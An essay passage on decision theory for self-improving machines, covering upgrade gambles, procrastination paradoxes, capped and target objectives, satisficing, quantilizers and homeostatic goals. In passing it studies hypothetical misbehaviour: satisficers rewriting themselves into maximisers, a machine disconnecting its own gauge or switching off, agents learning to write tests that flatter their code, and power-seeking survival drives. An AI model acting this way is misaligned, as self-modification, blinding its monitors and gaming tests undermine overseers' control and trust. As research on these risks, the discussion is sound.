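One milder option is to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, an agent transforms the probabilities before multiplying them by utilities. If it squares them, an even chance of success counts as a quarter, so the tripling upgrade is worth only 0.75 and the machine refuses. But it would accept an upgrade that multiplied its capability by five, since a quarter of five is 1.25. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this kind of caution never removes recklessness while utility is unbounded, because a large enough prize outweighs any fixed penalty.

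The machine could also ignore very small probabilities, say those below one in a thousand. That doesn't help if it judges each upgrade separately, because each has an even chance of success. If it judges whole plans, it rejects a plan of ten upgrades, which succeeds once in 1,024 times, and accepts a plan of nine, which succeeds once in 512. But once it has survived the first upgrade, it can make a new plan for nine more, so it never reaches the point where it meant to stop. Beckstead and Thomas object that the rule also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" may be a single outcome with probability 1/2, or a huge number of slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability. They repair the rule by discounting only the unusually good and unusually bad ends of the range, but find that the repaired version is extremely timid.

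### Whether the offers would keep coming

The forum post *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* objects to using averages at all for this sort of game. In its example, Bob bets all his money in every round and has a 60 per cent chance of winning each one. After ten rounds, his chance of having any money is about 0.6 per cent. The post argues that expected value describes his game badly because almost everything that can happen to him is far from the average. It recommends looking at how one player's money grows over time, an approach it takes from Ole Peters.

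A player offered a repeated triple-or-nothing bet gets the fastest long-run growth by staking a quarter of his money each time. A win then multiplies his money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.75, so one of each leaves him 12.5 per cent richer. A commenter on *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* replied that if Bob wants as much money as possible at the end, he should still bet it all every round. This is correct if "as much as possible" means the highest average. The case for Kelly betting challenges the assumption that a sensible agent would have that aim. Premise 2 says only that more capability is always better, and a machine can rank outcomes that way without maximising the average. To bet its existence, the machine must also maximise expected value and count three times the capability as three times the value. It could refuse the bet if the value it placed on capability were capped or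 rose more slowly than capability itself.

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers use ideas from ruin theory, the mathematics of how gamblers and insurers go broke. They give agents negative goals, which they call repellors, to get well-defined results as the time horizon grows without end. Ruin suits this purpose because the chance that it has already happened never falls over time and can't exceed 1. By this measure, accepting every upgrade is the worst policy and refusing every one is the safest. But a machine whose only goal was to avoid ruin would have no reason to improve, so it would need another goal as well.

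A machine that can copy itself can avoid risking everything in a simpler way, by installing the upgrade on a copy. If the upgrade fails, it loses only the copy. This works for most software changes, but not for running the machine's only processor at an untested voltage or building a successor that might turn against its maker.

It is also doubtful that enough such upgrades exist. Ten triplings multiply capability by 59,049, and few technologies can improve that much before they reach limits of energy or materials. If an upgrade has an even chance of destroying the machine, the machine refuses it unless it at least doubles capability. If successive upgrades would multiply capability by 3, 2.5 and 1.8, the machine takes the first two and stops, with one chance in four of having survived. It would refuse even the tripling if it could instead use the same time to raise its capability by 60 per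 cent without risk. A long run of gambles ending in near-certain destruction is therefore unlikely outside a thought experiment. One or two gambles are easier to imagine, and the first alone destroys half of the machines that take it.

If the offers never ran out, the machine would have no best plan. Accepting eleven upgrades and then stopping is better than accepting ten, and twelve is better than eleven, but accepting every upgrade leads to destruction with probability 1 and is worth nothing. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which each choice in an endless series looks right but the whole series leads to a result far worse than the values along the way suggest.

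Bets that each look favourable can even add up to a sure loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe an endless series of bets on when a tossed coin will first land tails. The first bet wins $3 if that happens on toss 1. The second loses $4 if it happens on toss 1 and wins $9 if it happens on toss 2. The third loses $10 on toss 2 and wins $21 on toss 3, and the stakes keep growing in the same way. Every bet has a positive expected value, but a player who takes them all loses exactly $1, whichever toss first lands tails. If it is toss 1, he wins $3 and loses $4, and if it is toss 2, he wins $9 and loses $10.

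### Work that is always better tomorrow

The same pattern can appear without any risk. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Whatever day we choose to drink it, the next day would be better, but if we always wait, we never taste it.

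A machine can fall into the optimization trap by always putting off its task to improve itself first. Suppose a railway asks its scheduling machine for one timetable and sets no deadline. Each morning, the machine calculates that one more day of self-improvement would produce a better timetable, so it spends the day on its planning code. The railway never gets a timetable, even though the machine's only goal is to produce a good one.

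Arntzenius and colleagues tell a similar story about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The next evening he gets the same offer again, with the two days he has already earned still to come. He accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. The scheduler is in much the same position if each day in the workshop should allow more good work later. Arntzenius and colleagues attribute the man's mistake to judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. He gains from a day in Hell only if he eventually stops accepting and spends the days in Heaven he has earned.

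Marcus Hutter has remarked that immortal agents are lazy. An agent that will live forever and doesn't discount the future loses nothing by putting off a task for a day, and the same is true the next day.

Even with a cap on value, a strict maximiser can keep postponing the start. Suppose a timetable begun on day n is worth n/(n + 1). It is worth 0.5 if begun on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99, and it never reaches 1. Waiting from day 99 to day 100 adds only about 0.0001, but a strict maximiser will wait for any gain if waiting has no downside.

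Now add a 2 per cent chance each day that something destroys the machine. A plan to start on day n is then worth

0.98ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

This comes to 0.490 for day 1, 0.7593 for day 6, 0.7596 for day 7, 0.756 for day 8 and 0.131 for day 100. The machine should start on day 7. By then, another day of preparation would improve the timetable by less than 2 per cent, which doesn't make up for the risk of never writing it.

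In this example, the best day depends only on p, the daily chance of destruction. It is the first day n for which (n + 1)² is at least 1/p.

| Daily chance of destruction | Best day to start |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 2% | 7 |
| 1% | 9 or 10 |
| 0.1% | 31 |
| 0.01% | 99 or 100 |

A machine that maintains itself well therefore has a reason to start later. Two units of upkeep cut the ten-unit machine's daily risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A scheduler with the same risks would start on day 3 at 10 per cent and on day 9 or 10 at 1 per cent. This delay is sensible because it leads to a better timetable, and a machine would wait forever only if it assumed its own risk was zero.

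The daily risk of destruction ends the postponement here because each day's percentage gain keeps shrinking. The same happens if the timetable's value rises by one unit a day without any cap. At a 2 per cent daily risk, the best day is then day 49 or 50. But if the value rises by 3 per cent a day, each day of waiting multiplies the expected result by 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.009, so the machine keeps waiting even with its eventual destruction included in the calculation. This is the tripling gamble spread over many days. Endless waiting therefore requires growth that keeps outpacing the risk, which an objective with a fixed cap can't supply.

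### A button that nobody presses

The scheduler gains something by waiting. A machine can also put off a task forever without any gain, just by trusting its later self. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent that wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. The task could equally be sending a copy of its files to another building. The agent reasons as follows:

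1. Suppose I don't press the button now. I will be in exactly the same situation at the next step.
2. I will then either press it or have found a sound argument that it will still get pressed later.
3. In both cases the button gets pressed, so I needn't press it now.

The agent reasons in the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

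An agent might have a fallback plan, pressing a button that gets its task done, and depart from it only when it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Before such an agent can approve a new version of itself, it has to trust that whatever the new version proves is true. If the designers add a rule that lets the agent trust its own proof system, it can approve safe rewrites. But by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, the rule also makes the proof system inconsistent, so the agent could prove anything. Without the rule, the agent can't justify even obviously safe rewrites. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Because the agent can't trust its successor, it falls back on pressing the button, which gets the task done but leaves the agent unimproved.

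Fallenstein and Soares discuss a compromise in which each version trusts only systems weaker than its own. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites, and they don't consider this satisfactory. A more promising method uses an endless series of proof systems, each of which trusts the next about a limited class of statements, such as "up to this time, the AI does not destroy the world". If the agent also discounts later rewards, it can justify rewrites indefinitely.

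The limits on the class of statements matter. Yudkowsky (2013), a note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of theories, each of which proves the next fully sound. These theories all have only "nonstandard" models, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number. Roughly, such a theory can include the statement that the button gets pressed at some step, even though that step comes after step 1, step 2 and every other step that could ever arrive.

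The paradox can also arise when agents estimate probabilities instead of relying on formal proof. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent estimates the probability that a later one will press the button, and has to press it only if that probability is below 1. If every agent is certain that a later one will press it, their forecasts are all consistent and nobody does. Commenters replied that the reasoning is like a recursion with no base case. If the universe is finite, or the chain of successors has to end, some agent will know that it is the last and will press the button. One commenter doubted that such endless deferral could happen in real life.

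Slight distrust also helps. If a machine assigns a 1 per cent chance to no later version copying the files, and copying them takes the same effort now or later, it should copy them now. The paradox is therefore weak as a prediction about real machines. It is stronger as a warning to anyone who designs a machine to approve its own successors, because complete trust between versions can leave a task undone even when doing it would serve every version's goals.

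### Deadlines, discounting and binding

The simplest remedy for postponement is a deadline. If the railway will accept no timetable after day 30, a scheduler that ignores the chance that it won't survive until then starts on day 30 and produces a result worth about 0.97. It has no reason to start earlier. The deadline also has to be a fixed date, because if it were moved a day later every morning, the scheduler would never start.

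Discounting gives the machine a reason to start before the deadline. A discount factor of 0.98 a day has the same effect in the formula as a 2 per cent risk, so even a machine that expected to live forever would start on day 7. But with this factor, the first 228 days account for 99 per cent of the value of a steady reward that lasts forever. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a defender of the problem's importance asks whether a wonderful civilisation that died after some length of time could ever be almost as good as one that existed indefinitely. Someone who answers no will be reluctant to build a machine that discounts future rewards.

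A machine could instead bind itself by committing now to a plan it can't later revise. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate the value of this with an example called Satan's Apple, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adds numbers to it. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, speeding up so that he makes infinitely many offers in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden and she loses 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece leaves her better off, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. The whole apple is worth only 1, so here too a cap doesn't prevent the trouble.

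If Eve can bind herself at the start, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. If she can't, and believes that taking one piece has no influence on what she does later, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece. They blame the bad result on her situation rather than her reasoning. Meacham disagrees and argues that a bad result still counts against a decision rule even if it affects only agents who can't bind themselves. A machine's builder doesn't have to settle this, because the builder can change the decision rule or give the machine a way to bind itself.

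A self-improving machine could try to bind itself by writing "start the timetable on day 99" into its own code. But on day 99 it will calculate that day 100 is better, and it can delete the line, so the rule works only if it also removes the machine's power to change it. No day is the best one to choose, because a later day would always give a slightly better timetable. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that when value has an upper limit, an agent in this position should pick a large number. With such a limit, day 99 already gives the scheduler 99 per cent of what it could ever get. Without one, they can only rank the choices, and every choice has a better one above it.

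Binding can also help with routine upkeep. In another example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the prize, so he is indifferent each time, says "0" every time and wins nothing. They think that, if he can, he should resolve at the start to say "1" on every occasion. A machine whose safety checks matter only in the long run is in a similar position, and it does better to follow a fixed schedule than to decide afresh each day.

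None of these remedies does much about the tripling upgrade. An improver can bind itself to stop after ten upgrades, but a plan of eleven has a higher expected value, and ten already leave it only one chance in 1,024 of surviving. A deadline limits the number of offers without making any of them less attractive. Steep enough discounting would work, since if each upgrade takes a day, the machine refuses once its daily discount factor falls below 2/3. But the ten-unit machine stops doing its upkeep at any factor below about 0.74, so a discount steep enough to make it refuse the upgrade would also lead it to let its battery run flat.

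## Whether a bounded objective prevents the neglect

A bounded objective limits how much a machine can gain by improving, without shortening its planning horizon as a steep discount would. The term covers at least four designs. With a cap, more capability is always worth more, but its total value never exceeds some maximum. With a target, the machine tries to reach a set level, such as 100 points, and gains nothing by going beyond it. A satisficing machine accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Under homeostasis, the machine keeps several quantities within set ranges, where too much is as bad as too little.

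### Capped and curved values

Suppose a machine values a capability of c at c/(c + 1). A capability of 1 is then worth 0.5, a capability of 3 is worth 0.75 and a capability of 99 is worth 0.99, but the value never reaches 1. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the same curve for an agent that makes paper clips, and notes that such an agent always prefers more paper clips but has less interest in small chances of enormous gains.

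Now offer this machine the upgrade that triples its capability or destroys it, with even odds. At a capability of 1, refusing is worth 0.5 and accepting is worth ½ × 0.75 = 0.375, so the machine refuses. A weaker machine may still accept, because accepting is better whenever

½ × 3c/(3c + 1) > c/(c + 1),

which is true for every c below 1/3. A machine that starts at 0.1 takes the upgrade, takes it again at 0.3, and refuses at 0.9, by which time it has had one chance in four of surviving. One that starts at 0.01 takes four upgrades and has one chance in sixteen. Someone has to decide how much capability counts as one unit, and this choice, which looks like bookkeeping, determines how many times the machine risks its existence.

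The cap also ends long runs of small gambles. The uncapped machine accepts a 1 per cent risk of destruction for a 2 per cent gain in capability every time it is offered. The capped machine accepts only while its capability is below about 0.96. If it starts at 0.5, it stops after 33 of these upgrades and has about a 72 per cent chance of surviving them all. It never accepts a risk of destruction above 1/(c + 1), however large the gain. With c as its current capability, that limit is 10 per cent at a capability of 9 and 1 per cent at 99.

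A value can also rise more and more slowly without having a cap.

| Value of capability c | Tripling or destruction at c = 1 | Gain that makes even odds acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| c | accepts | anything more than double |
| √c | refuses | anything more than fourfold |
| log(1 + c) | indifferent | more than threefold at c = 1, more than a hundredfold at c = 98 |
| log c | refuses | none |
| c/(c + 1) | refuses | none once c reaches 1 |

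If the machine values the square root of its level, an offer to triple it is worth ½ × 1.73, or about 0.87, compared with 1 for refusing, so the machine refuses. A fivefold gain is worth about 1.12, so the machine accepts it, and it would accept the same offer again at every later level. After ten fivefold upgrades, its chance of surviving is one in 1,024, the same as after ten triplings.

The logarithm of capability is much stricter. It falls without limit as capability approaches zero, so no prize makes up for any chance of ending at zero. That is why the Kelly bettor, who in effect maximises the expected logarithm of his money, never stakes all of it. But even with upkeep, the ten-unit machine has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day. If failure counts as zero capability, all its plans are worth minus infinity, and it has no reason to prefer upkeep to neglect. Using log(1 + c) solves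 that problem by making zero capability worth zero, but then the machine will again gamble for a large enough prize.

A cap's effect on routine upkeep depends on whether the value outlasts the machine. A machine with a capability of 99 has a value of 0.99, just below the cap of 1. If destruction reduces that value to zero, the machine has 0.99 to lose and less than 0.01 to gain from further improvement. Removing a 2 per cent chance of destruction is then worth about 0.02, more than all further improvement could add, so the machine should put most of its effort into repairs and defence. If the goal is instead the highest capability it ever reaches, destruction can't take away the 0.99. Survival can then add less than 0.01, so the machine has very little reason to recharge.

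A cap also doesn't prevent neglect when the machine plans only a short time ahead. If the ten-unit machine plans only one day ahead, it can earn ten points by skipping upkeep or eight by doing it. Ten points have a higher value than eight on every curve in the table, so the machine skips upkeep under all of them.

### Targets

Suppose the ten-unit machine has a goal of 100 points and gets no credit for fewer. Without upkeep it needs ten days and has to survive the first nine evenings, so its chance of success is 0.9⁹, or roughly 39 per cent. With two units of upkeep it needs thirteen days, but its chance rises to 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent. With four units it needs seventeen days, and its chance is about 87 per cent. The machine therefore chooses two units, as it did when its goal had no limit.

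With a goal of 10 points, the best choice changes to no upkeep, because the machine can then earn all ten on the first day and is certain to succeed. With two units of upkeep it needs a second day, and its chance of success drops to 99 per cent. Two units beat none for every target above ten, because the machine then has to last at least one night. A target therefore acts much like a horizon, giving the machine a reason for upkeep only when the job takes long enough.

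A target can also make a machine more reckless. Suppose a machine has a capability of 1, needs a capability of 3, and can only get there through an upgrade that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working and otherwise destroys it. Staying at 1 is worth nothing under this goal, so the machine accepts. If its target is 59,049, it will take all ten tripling upgrades. Giving partial credit for falling short of the target reduces this recklessness somewhat. If value rises evenly up to the target of 3, a machine at 2 already has two-thirds of the maximum and refuses the even-odds upgrade, but a machine at 1 still accepts it.

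Once the machine reaches its target, it may have no further reason to survive, depending on whether the target is an achievement or a state. If its goal is to earn 100 points, it has finished when it earns them, and a flat battery the next morning doesn't undo that. But a machine whose goal is to stay at a capability of 100 has to maintain itself for as long as the goal lasts. Some designers would prefer the machine that finishes, since it has no motive to resist being switched off. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* thinks agents that pursue a goal until they meet some criterion and then stop are an important class, and calls them "stopping superintelligences". A company that needs such a machine again would have to give it another goal or do the upkeep itself.

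Even with a bounded objective, the machine may not stop, because it may not be certain that it has finished. Bostrom considers an agent that maximises expected utility and wants only to make 32 paper clips. After making them, it can use spare resources to test whether all 32 meet the specification, then test again in case the first test was wrong. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, makes the same point about an agent that makes ten paper clips and always gains more by checking them than by doing nothing. Suppose the improver is 99 per cent sure that it has earned its 100 points, and each check lets it find and correct half of any remaining errors. The first check raises its chance of success by half a percentage point and the tenth by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, but a strict maximiser makes every check.

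This machine would not neglect its upkeep, because it has to keep running to keep checking. That gives it a reason to recharge, repel intruders and even collect more hardware, so its owners may never get the modest machine they asked for. Bostrom assumes that further checks have no relevant downside and that no other action has a higher expected utility. His argument also applies only while the machine can still affect its goal. If the 100 points have to be earned by midnight on Friday, the machine has nothing to gain from a check on Saturday. Gallow's Sia, who has to deliver milk as soon as possible, has no such deadline. She hurries to the shop, but after the delivery she could check forever whether the milk arrived, since late milk is better than none.

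A target that resets every day avoids several of these problems. Suppose the ten-unit machine has to earn eight points each day and gets no credit for a ninth. That leaves the two units of effort it needs for charging, backups and basic security. Upkeep no longer takes effort from improvement, so premise 3 fails even for a single day. A machine that counts tomorrow's target as well as today's will do its upkeep, and it always has another day to prepare for. A target of nine points would bring back the conflict by leaving only one unit for upkeep.

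### Satisficing

The American economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisfice" in 1956 by combining "satisfy" and "suffice". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he had already sought a definition of rational behaviour that accounted for the properties of the organism making the choice. People and animals rarely have the information or time to find the best option, so they accept one that is good enough.

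For a machine, the answer depends on how the designers define "good enough". Armstrong's satisficer aims for a set expected value. If the target is nine paper clips, it stops when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. If the ten-unit machine worked this way and its threshold were an expected lifetime gain of 100 points, it could meet the threshold with no upkeep, two units or four. It would have no reason to prefer any of these plans, so it could settle for no upkeep at all. A commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that satisficing isn't well defined until someone specifies what the agent does when several options are good enough.

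A good rule for choosing among the plans that meet the threshold can produce more upkeep than maximising does. If the threshold is 600 points and the machine takes the safest plan that meets it, the machine chooses four units of upkeep, which yield about 667 points, whereas the maximiser chooses only two units.

A threshold on expected value also permits very risky gambles. Ten tripling upgrades give an expected capability of 57.7, which satisfies a machine with a threshold of 50, even though its chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024. Another commenter recommends applying the limit to each outcome before taking the average. Every capability above 50 then counts as 50, so the ten upgrades are worth only about 0.05. A machine that maximises this limited value takes three upgrades, reaching 27 if it survives, and then stops. But this machine is a capped maximiser, which Armstrong explicitly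 says is not what he means by a satisficer.

### Whether a satisficer stays one

Armstrong argues that becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to meet its threshold. A maximiser's expected value is at least as high as a satisficer's, because a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected value and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If working out a good plan is difficult and rewriting a few lines of code is easy, the satisficer can change the code and leave the planning to the maximiser it becomes. Armstrong concludes that unless designers find a reliable way to forbid this, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

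A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paper clips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected prize is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which isn't enough. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss, because she would then hold out for ten and her expected prize would be exactly nine.

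Sally needs the rewrite only because she judges each move separately. If she could choose a whole strategy at the start and stick to it, she could plan to refuse the nine and remain a satisficer. Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer already above its threshold has no need to change. Armstrong replied that the change would also be satisfactory, so nothing rules it out. His title therefore overstates his argument, since some satisficers have a reason to become maximisers but the rest only lack a reason not to. Even without such a reason, a machine that rewrites its own code every day might still become a maximiser.

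The change could even improve upkeep. A satisficer that has settled for 100 expected points without upkeep would, as a patient maximiser, start doing two units of upkeep a day and expect 800 points. It would also start accepting every tripling upgrade.

Designers might try to prevent lapses by requiring the machine to keep its expected value above the threshold from then on. Armstrong objects that the machine could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off once it has reached the threshold. Without new information, its estimate could never fall. A machine that has to remain confident that its battery is charged could disconnect the gauge while the reading is good, and nothing would then warn it that the battery was running down.

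A satisficer can also come to value its survival without becoming a maximiser. The counting result from Turner's group covered only agents that take the best action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to many other ways of choosing, provided they are retargetable, meaning that a change of settings can redirect the choice from death to survival. In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once to a ghost or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. An agent that picks one of these three outcomes at random survives two times in three, whatever its goal.

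An agent that always goes to the ghost, whatever its goal, isn't retargetable. A machine that edits its code every day, whatever its goal, resembles that agent, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to recharge.

The result concerns most settings of a decision rule, and a particular machine may have one of the others. For example, the ten-unit satisficer with a threshold of 100 can accept a plan without upkeep, though most higher thresholds up to 800 would rule that plan out.

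### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a more exact version of satisficing. It starts from a base distribution, which lists possible actions and gives each a probability, such as the chance that a human engineer would take it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the machine ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent. *When to use quantilization* calls this fraction q, so a machine that picks from the top tenth is a 0.1-quantilizer.

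Suppose an engineer in charge of a self-improving machine forgets to recharge it on one day in a thousand, and those days have the highest scores because all the effort goes into the code. A maximiser that looks only at today's score would skip the charger every day. A 0.1-quantilizer skips it on at most one day in a hundred, because discarding nine-tenths of the distribution makes any remaining action at most ten times as likely. A 0.01-quantilizer skips it on at most one day in ten. Taylor proves the same limits for harm in general. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm as following the base distribution would, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much.

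Choosing q therefore means choosing how much risk to accept. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, but also raises the risk, until the machine fails, possibly without warning. In the charging example, a machine that picks from the top thousandth may skip the charger every day, just as the maximiser does. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. If the engineers skip their backups one day in five and get more coding done on those days, the top fifth may consist entirely of days without backups. *When to use quantilization* assumes that people may leave some failures out of the score, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. That assumption looks doubtful for backups, which are easy to forget both in practice and when writing a score.

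Repetition weakens the protection too. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the machine has a one in a hundred chance of skipping the charger each day, it has about a 63 per cent chance of skipping it at least once in a hundred days, compared with about 10 per cent for the engineer.

Taylor's design answers Armstrong's objection. Building a maximiser isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, even though it may be a good way to satisfice. If human engineers would almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will seldom do so either, even when a maximiser would bring higher expected utility. Demski and Garrabrant are less confident, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds a new agent.

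Both can be right, because the danger depends on how often a bad rewrite appears in the base distribution. Programmers often replace a random choice with the best available one, since this usually makes a program work better. If one rewrite in 500 makes this change to the machine's own decision rule, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose such a rewrite up to one time in five. Over ten rewrites, the chance that it has turned itself into a maximiser could reach about 89 per cent. This problem arises constantly for a quantilizer whose daily work is to rewrite itself, but not for one that plays chess. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also includes quantilizers in its analysis of retargetable decision rules, so choosing from the top few per cent doesn't in itself remove the tendency to stay alive.

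*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses limiting optimisation in a different way, by training an agent on shorter stretches of work. In its programming example, no stretch includes both writing the tests and writing the code, so the agent doesn't learn to write tests that will make its later code look good. Shortening the horizon is risky for upkeep, since a ten-unit machine that always looks three days ahead never does any. The proposal compensates by rewarding each step according to a supervisor's approval. A supervisor who looks a year ahead can approve of a trip to the charger, which gives the agent an immediate reason to go. The paper acknowledges that a very powerful agent could still exploit this approval.

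### Several needs held in range

A body needs moderate amounts of heat and water, not as much as possible. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, used the term "essential variables" for the quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, that an animal must keep within limits to survive. In the 1940s he built a machine called the Homeostat to illustrate the idea. It had four linked units, each with a needle that the other units could move. If a needle moved too far from the centre, a switch changed that unit's wiring at random, and the changes continued until all four needles settled. The Homeostat was in a sense a self-modifying machine, but it changed itself only when a needle was out of range.

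The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that artificial agents should have goals of this type. An agent would have several needs at once, and too much of anything would count against it as well as too little. It couldn't make up for neglecting one need by doing extremely well at another, and it would rest when all of them were satisfied. One way to score the agent is to add up the squared distance of each quantity from its target. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones with the same total. Pihlakas and colleagues have tested language models on such goals in experiments called BioBlue.

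Suppose a machine's battery charge is 50 points below target and its skill is 20 points below. The penalty for each gap is the square of its size, and one unit of effort closes 10 points of either gap. Charging cuts the penalty by 900, from 50² to 40², while practising the skill cuts it by 300, from 20² to 10², so the machine charges first. The next two units of charging cut the penalty by 700 and 500. Both gaps are then 20 points, and the machine divides its effort between them. If the penalty were the size of the gap instead of its square, every unit of effort would cut it by 10, and the machine would have no reason to work on the larger gap first.

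The calculation changes if skill has no target and every 10 points of it earn a fixed reward of 1,000. For a charge gap of g, one unit of charging brings a relief of

g² − (g − 10)² = 20g − 100,

which is more than 1,000 only when g is above 55. The machine now puts off charging until the gap passes 55. If its target is a charge of 90 per cent, that means waiting until the battery falls below 35 per cent, which is late but still safe. The relief from charging can never exceed 1,700, however, because the gap can't exceed 90. If 10 points of skill earn 2,000, a machine that compares only the immediate results never charges at all. One unbounded reward can therefore undo the protection that a bounded need provides, and whether it does depends on its size. A machine that looked further ahead might still charge, for the usual reason that a flat battery would end its supply of rewards.

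A machine with a target for both quantities doesn't need that foresight. A low battery counts against it immediately, so it will go to the charger even if it plans only one step ahead. None of the caps, curves or simple targets on capability could make an impatient machine recharge this way, because they left upkeep as a means to something else. Homeostasis makes upkeep part of the final goal, which contradicts premise 4 even on the narrow reading.

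A bounded objective also contradicts premises 1 and 2, since a machine with a fixed target for its skill isn't driven to improve without limit. Once its skill is above the target, further practice makes its score worse. Builders who want continued improvement could keep raising the target, but if it rises too quickly, the machine will neglect its upkeep again. Suppose the skill target rises by 10 points a day, the battery loses 10 points a day, and the machine has one unit of effort a day, which is enough to make up only half of those 20 points. Because the penalties are squared, the machine divides its effort equally between skill and battery. Each gap then grows by about 5 points a day, and a battery that starts at its target of 90 per cent is flat in a little over two weeks.

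Scoring the machine by squared gaps could also lead it to let itself stop. Such a score has penalties and no rewards, and Martin and colleagues found that an agent in that situation prefers death, because an agent that has stopped scores zero. With gaps of 50 and 20, the machine in the example scores −2,900 at every step. If it plans far enough ahead and can't close its gaps quickly, letting the battery die may be its best plan. The builders could avoid this by giving it a fixed 20,000 points at every step and subtracting the penalties, provided that the penalties never total more than that. Stopping would then always lower the machine's score.

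A critic of Pihlakas's proposal objected that a moderate machine might create an immoderate one. If moderation only makes the machine reluctant to spend effort, it can start a copy that guards its paper clips constantly, with almost no effort of its own. Pihlakas replies that the copy's excesses could push the original machine's other quantities out of range, and that a properly built copy should have the same set of needs. His reply works if the machine predicts what the copy will do and counts the effects as its own. Pihlakas describes homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and says that building trustworthy successors remains an important problem.

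Homeostasis is better suited to upkeep than to threats. Charge, temperature, free storage and the age of the latest backup are easy to measure, so designers can set a range for each. An intruder who copies the machine's files may not change any of these measurements. Designers could add the number of unknown network connections, with a target of zero, and the machine would then react to this intruder, but not to one who used a stolen password. The machine can respond to a danger that none of its measurements detect only if it predicts that the danger will eventually push one of them out of range.

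## Making self-improvement pay for the resources it uses

Unlike a bounded objective, an explicit resource tradeoff leaves the machine's drive to improve unlimited. Improvement and upkeep share the same limited resources, and the machine weighs each use of them against the uses it displaces. If it spends an hour on its code, it counts the safety it could have gained in that hour as a loss.

### The best amount of upkeep

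Suppose a machine has a budget of B units of effort a day. It spends x of them on upkeep and the rest on improvement, where each unit gains one point. At the end of each day it fails for good with probability p(x), which falls as upkeep rises. A patient machine, like the ten-unit machine when it counts every future day in full, expects a lifetime gain of

(B − x) / p(x).

A little more upkeep has two effects. It reduces each day's improvement, by a fraction of 1/(B − x) for each extra unit, and it lengthens the machine's expected life in proportion to the fall in p. The machine should keep adding upkeep until the two balance:

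−p′(x)/p(x) = 1/(B − x).

The left side is the proportional fall in the chance of failure for each extra unit of upkeep. The ten-unit machine stopped at two units of upkeep because each of the next two would have cut its chance of failure by only about 5 per cent and reduced its daily improvement by at least an eighth.

Now suppose upkeep works much better, with p(x) = 0.1 × e⁻ˣ. The risk is again 10 per cent a day without upkeep, but each extra unit of upkeep cuts it by about 63 per cent, however many units the machine already spends. The left side of the rule is always 1, so the two sides are equal when B − x = 1. With a budget of ten units, the best amount to spend on upkeep is nine.

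| Units on upkeep | Points a day | Average working life | Expected lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 days | 100 points |
| 2 | 8 | 74 days | 591 points |
| 5 | 5 | 4 years | 7,421 points |
| 8 | 2 | 82 years | 59,619 points |
| 9 | 1 | 222 years | 81,031 points |
| 10 | 0 | 603 years | 0 points |

As the machine's budget grows, a larger share goes to upkeep. The machine always keeps exactly one unit a day for improvement, so with 100 units a day it would use 99 for upkeep. If it doubled its resources, the whole increase would go to upkeep.

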